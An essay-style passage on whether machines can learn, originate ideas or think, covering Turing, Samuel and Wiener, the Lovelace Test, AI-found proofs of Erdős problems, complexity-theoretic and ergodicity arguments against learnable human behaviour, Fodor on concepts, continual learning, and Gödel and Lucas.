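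Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might in fifty years produce a program that could play the imitation game, if they never had to throw anything away. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The teacher could use rewards and punishments, which need not involve any feelings in the machine. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Because these signals convey very little information, Turing also wanted the machine to learn a language in which the teacher could give it orders. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again, much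 as evolution does, but faster. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His proposal leaves open whether teaching on any feasible scale could produce a humanlike mind.

A very small program is enough to show how fixed rules can produce learning. It answers any number x with w × x, where w is an adjustable number, or weight, that starts at 0. Its task is to learn the rule y = 2x from a single example, x = 1 and y = 2. Each time it receives the example, it moves w halfway towards the value that would have given the right answer. Since x is 1, the instruction is:

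new w = w + 0.5 × (y − w)

| Time shown | Program's answer | Right answer | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

After n showings, w is 2 − 2/2ⁿ, so after ten it is about 1.998. If someone then enters 7, a number the program has not been given before, it outputs about 13.99. The value w approaches comes from the example and appears nowhere in the code. With the example x = 1, y = 5, the same code would move w to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, and eventually arbitrarily close to 5.

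So the claim that a machine's rules never change holds for the instruction for adjusting w, but not for the rule the program uses to answer questions. Turing's comparison with a constitution relies on this distinction. A critic could say that w is only a stored number, and that "multiply by w" was the rule all along. But every program on a universal machine is stored data, so the critic would also have to say that a computer's rules stay the same when its owner replaces a chess program with a payroll program. The rules that do stay fixed are like the laws of chemistry in a child's brain, which don't change when the child learns to read.

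The example is much weaker against the claim about credit. The programmer didn't put the 2 in, but whoever chose the example did, and that person knew the answer, so the credit has only moved from one person to another. Suppose instead that the 2 is a measurement, the number of centimetres a spring stretches under a one-kilogram weight. Then nobody chose it, and the person who typed it in may have learned it a moment earlier. This shows that not everything in a trained program has to come from a person's mind. It doesn't show that the program originates anything, since it has only approached a number that someone measured.

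Tracing influences back like this can also deny originality to people. Turing asked who could be sure that his own "original work" was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles. We still credit a student with a proof if her teachers supplied the methods and she found the way to combine them. Originality depends on whether the decisive step was already in what the student or program received. A program with one weight had already received its decisive step, the number 2. A better test would be a program that becomes good at something without anyone supplying the right answers.

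### Samuel, Wiener and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, wrote a program of this kind for checkers, or draughts. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded and named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how such programs worked. A machine that doesn't learn gives a numerical value to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, adds these values up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review the record of earlier games and work out which weighting of the factors best matches the games that ended in wins. It then plays on with the new weighting.

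The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Samuel also had his program play against a slightly altered version of itself and kept the winner's settings. After repeated rounds, the surviving versions were stronger. They came from games the machine had played itself, so the credit can't simply go to someone who picked the examples. Samuel still supplied the rules, the goal and the method of learning.

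Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, these programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He thought they "unquestionably" showed originality, both in their tactics and in how they weighted the parts of their strategy. He rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that hasn't been put in, because he thought it made people complacent about dangerous machines. He allowed that people might, in principle, eventually understand every element of what a machine does, but warned that they might do so only long after it had acted. He also noted that the programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full.

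Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He knew that the program could beat him, but he denied that it originated anything. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argues, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as the machine's. Samuel didn't change his mind about Wiener's 1960 paper. When he later commented on another of Wiener's papers, he called it level-headed in contrast to some of the later ones, such as the 1960 paper.

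Both men could accept that the program won and that nobody had chosen its final weights. They disagreed about what counts as having been put into the program. Samuel included anything that follows from the programmer's instructions by the programmer's rules. A puzzle in Turing's paper shows how broad this standard is: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try numbers until it reaches 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. The programmer wrote the condition but may not have known the answer. By Samuel's standard, 81 was already in the program because the condition fixes it. But by that standard, Euclid's axioms already contained every theorem anyone has proved from them, and no later geometer originated any of those theorems.

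Samuel can avoid this result by saying that a geometer has a will and a machine doesn't. The choice he offers between magic and an illusory will shows that he was relying on this. But then the objection is that originating something is an exercise of freedom, which machines lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Lovelace's objection partly in this way. On this reading, no achievement by a checkers program could count against the objection, and its defenders need a separate argument that humans have a freedom machines can't have.

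### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to make the demand for originality testable. They complained that the Turing test encourages trickery, since the people who build systems to pass it know that they are fooling the judges. Under their alternative, roughly, an artificial system passes when it produces something and its human designer cannot explain how.

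A program that produces something new by accident has not originated it. The blogger tra38, in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, quotes an example in which a robot in a car factory mistakenly attaches a spare tire to a bumper instead of leaving it for the boot, and some designers see in this the beginnings of a new type of car. The mistake surprises everyone and may even be valuable, but the robot did not originate a new car. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Turing's surprises are enough to show that a program can originate something.

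The test seems to measure the designer's ignorance. Suppose a program composes a tune, and its designer can't explain how until a few days later. Neither the program nor the tune has changed, but the program no longer passes. The test would also favour careless designers over careful ones, unless it assumed a designer with plenty of time and skill. We don't apply this standard to people. If neuroscientists explained in detail how Beethoven came to write a quartet, he would still have written it.

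Whether a program passes depends heavily on what it takes to "account for" a result, and neither of two possible standards separates original work from routine work. The designer of a large neural network can explain that the examples changed the weights by a known rule and that the weights produced the output by ordinary arithmetic. That account is complete in one sense, and if it is enough, no neural network can ever pass. If the designer must instead explain why these particular weights gave this particular answer, many networks pass easily, including those that do routine work such as sorting junk mail.

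The test does have a more modest use. If a designer honestly can't explain a result, that is some evidence that nobody planted it, because a programmer who has hidden a sonnet in the code can easily say where it came from. But this is evidence about the designer, and asking the program for something that nobody has is a more direct way to rule out planting.

### Mathematics that nobody had

Unsolved mathematical problems meet this demand, and they are close to what Lovelace had in mind when she denied that the Engine could anticipate mathematical truths. Computers have contributed to new mathematics since at least the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Parts of the proof were too complex for people to check without a computer. But Appel and Haken devised the argument and told the machine which cases to work through,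 so its role fits easily into Lovelace's description of a machine that follows analysis and does what we know how to order.

Newer results are harder to fit in. Many concern the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, judges in *About FrontierMath* that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. It is difficult to see how the programmers, or the people who wrote the training text, could have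 put that solution into the program if none of them had it.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model did the mathematical reasoning, human researchers turned its output into papers, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, this check removes any need to trust the model's reasoning. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

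A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that an earlier model, GPT-5, had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had in fact found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the online list of Erdős problems, had not known about. This was useful, but it was retrieval, which is consistent with Lovelace's objection.

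The August results also lack a record of failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many, or how much guidance people gave. One real success would refute the claim that machines *cannot* originate anything, regardless of the number of failures. The amount of guidance does matter, because a person who suggests the crucial idea deserves the credit for it.

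A set of problems fixed in advance deals with both gaps. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced one on September 1. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Bloom picked 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and it works autonomously, so nobody can give it an idea along the way. Epoch AI's rules allow a model one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems, and GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model, solved two problems, or 3 per cent.

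Two out of 68 is a low score, but these are problems that professional mathematicians had left unsolved. Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the 68 as solved, but that count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it isn't a score for machines. All the solutions came after June 2026, the latest known training-data cutoff among the tested models. The models therefore can't have memorised them, which rules out an explanation like the one for GPT-5's supposed discoveries.

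A large number of new proofs would not by itself be strong evidence of originality. If a company released hundreds of machine-written papers at once, many of them might be routine extensions of known work. Someone would have to check whether each paper's formal statement matches the intended claim, whether anyone had already proved it, and how much people helped.

The results so far weaken the claim about credit. If a system finds a proof that nobody had, with nobody guiding it, then its programmers and the people who wrote its training text deserve the kind of credit that teachers and textbook writers deserve when a student proves something new, but not credit for the proof itself. The two problems that Astra solved under Epoch's conditions are better evidence for this than the ten that OpenAI chose to announce, even if the ten are more impressive as mathematics. The results add little to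 the case against the claim about foresight, which Lovelace's own Bernoulli program had already refuted. They don't bear on the claim about fixed rules, because a language model's weights normally stay the same while it works on a problem, so a system can apparently find a new proof without changing them.

A defender of Lovelace can still say that people set all these problems. Erdős asked the questions, Bloom chose 68 of them, and Epoch decided what would count as an answer. Even the most autonomous system did not decide for itself that a question was worth asking. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time on other people's questions, and we still call that thinking. But if originating something means starting it of one's own accord, new proofs don't show that a machine can do it.

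## Could human thought be learned from data?

A program that solves two open problems in mathematics can still be far from thinking as people do. The one-weight program learned its rule because the rule was very simple. Someone can accept that machines learn such rules and still deny that any feasible amount of data could teach them to do everything a human mind does. One group of researchers claims to have proved that no feasible amount could.

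### A proof that learning would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept computationalism for the sake of argument, and so grant that some program behaves as people do, but they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She can draw samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Situations and behaviours are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of a situation. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that acts in a humanlike way slightly more often than chance:

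Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's probability of success can shrink in the same way, so she doesn't have to succeed every time. If n is 100, one of two behaviours is humanlike, and the margin is 1/n², a program that gets 50.01 per cent right is good enough.

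A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, and intractable if no method does. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is too slow because 2ⁿ grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 10, the difference hardly matters, since n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. So an intractable problem can have a solution, and small cases of it can be easy.

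The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can sample pairs (x, y), where x has n digits and y is a single 0 or 1, and you know that one of these is true:

- Some short, fast program always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. Its success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

You have to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, even one that can make random choices. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody has proved this and that arguments of this kind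 depend on it.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some tractable method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give the method its samples, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

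If a perfect program exists, running the method enough times will very likely find a program that beats chance. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one. A tractable method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably. Hirahara's result rules that out, so AI-by-Learning is intractable too. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however impressive it looks, and that it is false to call human-level AI inevitable in the foreseeable future.

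### The behaviour in the proof need not be human

The mistake is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. A method could learn well from people and still fail on those patterns. Guerzhoy (2024) made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He notes that the original paper's appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof works, but it shows only that no tractable method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

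Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for example, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy shows why this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks had learned to do it by 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

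The networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, suited natural images. Nobody knows whether there is an equally suitable network design for learning human behaviour in general, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that there isn't.

A defender could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pen and paper can follow almost any algorithm, including those cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Human behaviour would then contain patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include people's working as well as their answers. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key that isn't in the data, no machine can learn to predict the result. But other people can't either, and we don't conclude that they can't think.

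Guerzhoy has since published his critique in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal in which the proof appeared. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, but the lack of such a proof is no reason to expect attempts to build it to fail.

Even a repaired proof would show less than has been claimed for it. It would show how the computation needed for learning grows as situations get longer without limit. But the situations people deal with have some finite size, and the growth rate alone doesn't determine how much computation is needed at that size.

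### Children and evolution

A child learns to behave like a person by watching and listening to other people for some years. Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that the child's mind is computational. If their proof did show, as they say, that no feasible process can learn to behave like a person, children would seem to be counterexamples.

They could answer that children don't learn everything from data, because they inherit a brain suited to the task. This is plausible, but an engineer could also build useful structure into a machine, and evolution had to produce the child's brain. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing them is intractable on the usual assumptions, then one of two surprising things is true. Either those assumptions are false, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps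 one that we can observe only because it produced us. He would rather doubt the assumptions, since it is simpler to conclude that the problem was not intractable.

The theorem is about imitating a given distribution of behaviour, so evolution isn't a counterexample to it. Evolution didn't have to match any particular behaviour, because any organism that survived and reproduced was good enough. It also took billions of years and involved an enormous number of organisms. So evolution is evidence that physical processes can produce human thought, but engineers with less time and fewer trials could still fail to do so.

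### When the future differs from the past

Human behaviour might also be impossible to learn because it never settles into a fixed pattern. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a version of this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, having first set it out in a 2022 book. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics can model only partially. They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence, since computers run mathematical models.

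Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run is the same as the average over all possible runs. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who wins as often as she loses has her money multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

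A player who starts with £100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for almost all of the average.

Machine learning adjusts a model until it makes few errors on past examples. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, this guarantees good results on future examples only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

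But non-ergodicity doesn't imply that the distribution changes. The rules of the gamble are the same in every round, so someone who watches enough rounds can learn the two factors and their probabilities, and calculate both averages. In an even simpler case, someone picks one of two coins at random, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and tosses it forever. Half of all the tosses across possible runs are heads, but any single run is all heads or all tails. The process isn't ergodic, yet you can predict every toss after the first.

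Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that human life keeps changing in ways that past data don't help with. Some changes are like this, and nobody could have learned much about daily life in 2020 from 2019 data. But people still spoke the same languages and wanted many of the same things, and a learner can rely on what stays the same. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible. As Guerzhoy observes, whether learning from the past works is a contingent fact about our universe, so anyone who says it can't work needs evidence about our universe.

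Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or word fragments that don't occur in their training material, if testers keep renewing the tests. Taken literally, this is already false, because GPT-6 Astra can't have found its solutions to the two Erdős problems in its training material. The weaker prediction that machines will cope badly when the world changes could still be true, since a new proof in an old branch of mathematics is hardly a new kind of situation.

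Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores make the models look more capable than they are. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. It also found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't show that machine intelligence is impossible.

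### Neural networks that can represent anything, and simulated brains

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the universal approximation theorem. By this theorem, a neural network with enough units in a single middle layer can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorem doesn't establish whether training would find the right weights. Guerzhoy also distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn, and finds that many arguments against language models are really about learning. Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem requires a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, whereas people's responses keep changing. This objection is less convincing. If Monday's events change your answer to a question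 on Tuesday, we can include those events in the input. Language models already do this on a small scale, since their answer to a question depends on the earlier conversation.

Another reply is that brains are physical systems and that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind in 1985, using a universal *quantum* computer. Landgrebe and Smith call the principle an unproven conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require the exact equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their environment, which nobody can obtain.

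That is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith explicitly don't claim that a complex system would be uncomputable if we knew how it worked. This matters to whether some possible digital computer could think, because a program can exist even if nobody can write it. Engineers also don't need a model of the brain to build something that does what brains do. Samuel's program beat him at checkers without any model of how he played. General intelligence is far harder than checkers, but the example shows that "no machine can think" doesn't follow from "we cannot model the brain" without further argument.

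Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one possible course of events, so it would not let us predict an open environment. But real people also live only one life each and can't predict what the world will do, so a simulated person with this limitation would share it with real thinkers.

People, like machines, also depend on past data. What they learn comes from their own past, and their inherited abilities come from the past of their species. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can nevertheless respond well to new situations without any preparation, which they call intelligence. As strict materialists, they also believe that the brain does this as a physical system. It follows that non-ergodic surroundings don't prevent a physical system from acting intelligently. To exclude computers, they would have to identify what the brain does in those situations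 and show that no program could do it. Our lack of a mathematical model of the brain is a limit on our knowledge, so it isn't enough to show this.

### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more basic problem about learning in *The Language of Thought* (1975). It applies to people as well as machines:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it against examples.
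2. To form the right hypothesis, you must already be able to think of the property in question.
3. Being able to think of that property is having the concept.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that they don't already have.

Suppose an experimenter shows you cards and tells you which are "blick". You guess that blick cards are the red squares, and further cards confirm it. You have learned a new word, but you could already think about red squares. If you had no concept of red, you could not have made that guess. Fodor accepted that we can build complex concepts out of simple ones. But he thought that most ordinary concepts can't be defined in simpler terms, so he concluded that we don't learn them.

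Fodor was a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, and he didn't offer this as an argument against thinking machines. If he was right, neither a machine nor a baby could learn any concepts if it started with none. A machine that started with the same concepts as a baby would be no worse off than the baby.

Many philosophers take the conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with the argument. Hilary Putnam objected in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that evolution could not have given us the concept of a carburettor, because it could not have anticipated carburettors. Fodor could reply that experience triggers such concepts without teaching them, but it is still hard to see why our ancestors would have inherited a readiness to acquire this one.

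In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey offered an account of how learning can produce new concepts. Young children recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean. They learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", often over many months. Eventually they notice that the next word in the list goes with a set with one more thing in it, which lets them work out what the other number words mean. Critics have replied that a child who notices this must already be able to think "one more", so Fodor's problem still applies.

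Neural networks suggest a different reply, that not all learning consists of testing hypotheses. The one-weight program adjusted a number to reduce its error, without ever considering the hypothesis that y is 2x. A follower of Fodor can point out that the program could only learn rules of the form y = w × x, so it would never learn to square a number. The available rules were fixed in advance, as they are in a large network.

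But a network with random weights doesn't have the concept of a dog, even if training could enable it to recognise dogs. If every concept a system could acquire counted as one it already had, Fodor's conclusion would be true but would put little limit on learning. He could also insist that adjusting weights is not really "learning", because the network never tests a hypothesis against evidence. That would be a dispute about the word, since the examples would still have given the network a new ability.

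### When a trained model stops learning

Engineers usually stop changing a language model's weights before they release it. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares such a model to a static database. Training fits the model to past data, and it then adapts poorly to situations unlike that data. Humans keep learning, so even a model that had learned a great deal from them might seem to lack something essential to thought.

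Whether the model has stopped learning depends on what we compare training to. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it during training. In our own history, evolution was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, by van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, likewise describes the training of language models as a very fast kind of evolution rather than as learning. If we compare training to evolution, a model with fixed weights is more like a newborn whose genes are fixed than an adult who has stopped learning, and we should ask what it can learn during use.

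A language model can learn something within a conversation. If you explain the rules of an invented game, a good model can apply them to positions you haven't described. Its weights stay the same, but the text of the conversation affects every later answer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that, in a simplified version of the basic unit of these models, adding text to the input has the same effect on the output as making a certain small change to the weights. So learning from a conversation and learning in the weights are less different than they seem. But the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless something stores it.

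Stored memory can make what a system learns last. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reviews its own successes and failures, writes down general lessons, and looks up the relevant ones when it gets a new task, much as a person might use a notebook. This works only if the system writes down the right lesson and finds it at the right time. Even then, reading a note about how to do something is often less useful than having practised it.

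Lasting changes to the weights are closer to practice, and researchers have begun to let models make them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model rewrite new passages as training material for itself. After training on this material, the model correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages without access to them, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the original passages alone. But as it made more of these updates, it got worse at the earlier material, a common problem with neural networks known as catastrophic forgetting.

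How much a model forgets when it learns something new depends heavily on the method. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts and then tested them on older questions. The score on the older questions fell by 89 per cent when they updated all the weights, but by only 11 per cent when they updated just a few memory entries that were especially relevant to the new facts. These experiments are small compared with a lifetime of human learning, but they show that a digital system can go on learning after its first training without losing most of what it knew.

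Thinking also doesn't seem to require much lasting learning. After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison, an American patient, could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and solve problems, and nobody concluded that he had stopped thinking. His case differs somewhat from a model's, because he had learned normally until he was an adult and could still pick up new physical skills. He kept the ability to hold new information in mind for a short time and use it, which he needed to follow a conversation from one sentence to the next.

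## Gödel's theorems and Lucas's argument

None of the arguments about learning identifies a particular task that people can do and no program can. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought he had found one. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) used the first of Gödel's two incompleteness theorems to argue that for any given machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can recognise and the machine cannot. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, traces the idea back to the logician Emil Post in 1921 and shows that Turing returned to it several times in the 1940s, but most critics have attacked Lucas's version.

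### What Gödel proved

Both theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference such that a machine can check whether something is a proof. The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf gives the exact conditions in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003). Let F be a formal system that includes the basic laws of adding and multiplying whole numbers. According to the first incompleteness theorem, there is an arithmetical statement G, the Gödel sentence of F, such that:

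- If F is consistent, F does not prove G.
- If F is ω-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G either.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. ω-consistency (omega-consistency) is a stronger condition. A system violates it by proving that some number has a property while also proving, case by case, that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. In 1936 the logician Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence that a consistent system can neither prove nor disprove, even if it is not ω-consistent.

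The second theorem applies if F contains Peano's axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, it does not prove Con(F), an arithmetical statement expressing that F is consistent.

The theorem applies only to systems that meet its conditions, not to every system that mentions numbers. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a formal system that proves or disproves every statement in its language. The theorem also doesn't show that G is unprovable in every system. If you add G to F as a new axiom, the larger system proves G in one line, although it has a different Gödel sentence.

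### How to build the sentence

Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers by giving every symbol a number. If "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, the formula 0 = 0 can have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, F can define the relation "x is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered y" using only arithmetic, and can prove or disprove that it holds for any two particular numbers.

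The hard part is to make a sentence refer to itself. Some formulas have a blank in them, such as "__ is even". Each of these has a number, and you can fill its blank with that number. Let fill(n) be the number of the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula n with n. Now take this formula:

No x is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered fill(__).

Suppose its number is k. Fill the blank with k, and the result is G:

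No x is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered fill(k).

By the definition of "fill", fill(k) is the number of G. So G is true if and only if F contains no proof of G.

Suppose that F proved G. The proof would have some number m, and F could prove by calculation that m is the number of a proof of G. But G implies that there is no such number, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, therefore, G has no proof, which makes G true. In that case F can also prove that 0 isn't the number of a proof of G, that 1 isn't, and so on for every number. If it still proved the negation of G, it would be ω-inconsistent.

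The second theorem follows because this reasoning can be carried out within F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G", written Con(F) → G. If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G, and we have just seen that only an inconsistent F can do that.

### A program that defeats any judge of halting

Turing's result about halting has a shorter proof, and it shows more clearly what Lucas's argument needs. Suppose someone claims to have written a program, `judge(p, x)`, that determines whether program p will ever stop when it receives the input x. The judge is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always gives an answer. No judge can be both, because of this program:

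```
contrary(p):
    answer = judge(p, p)
    if answer is "stops", loop forever
    if answer is "never stops", stop
```

Suppose `contrary` runs with its own text as the input. If the judge answers "stops", `contrary` loops forever, and if the judge answers "never stops", `contrary` stops, so both answers are wrong. A sound judge therefore cannot answer in this case, and `contrary` will wait forever.

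That means `contrary` never stops on its own text. Anyone who knows that the judge is sound can work this out, but the judge can never give it as an answer. We can build a judge from a formal system by having a computer search the system's proofs for one that settles whether p stops on x. If the system proves only truths, this judge is sound, so "`contrary` never stops on its own text" is a truth that the system cannot prove. This version requires the system to be sound, which is a stronger condition than the consistency Gödel assumed.

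Lucas said in a 1990 talk, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), that he had used Gödel's theorem because Turing's theorem shows only that a computer can't do something, and doesn't make it obvious that a mind can. But `contrary` shows both if we know the judge is sound. Gödel's theorem has a similar condition, and most of the dispute is about whether we can meet it.

### Lucas's argument and the game with the mechanist

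Lucas's opponent is the mechanist, who holds that the mind is a machine. The argument against any particular machine is:

1. A machine corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
3. I can see that this Gödel sentence is true.
4. So I am not that machine.

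Lucas defends the first premise by pointing out that a machine has a finite number of parts, so it can have only a finite number of types of operation and initial assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, a record of the machine's work is a formal proof. A source of random choices makes no difference if the machine uses it only to choose between legitimate steps. If the machine could also choose illegitimate ones, it might "prove" something false.

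Lucas extends the argument from one machine to all machines by comparing the dispute to a game. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the axioms, the improved machine has a new one. The mechanist can also add a rule that generates such sentences without end, but the rule must have a finite description, so the result is another formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

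Turing had already objected that we can only beat one machine at a time, and that another machine may be cleverer than we are. Lucas answers that beating one at a time is enough, because the mechanist claims that the mind is some particular machine, and Lucas only has to show, for each machine, that the mind is not that one. We can be able to beat any given machine without being able to beat all of them together, just as there is a number larger than any given number but no number larger than all of them.

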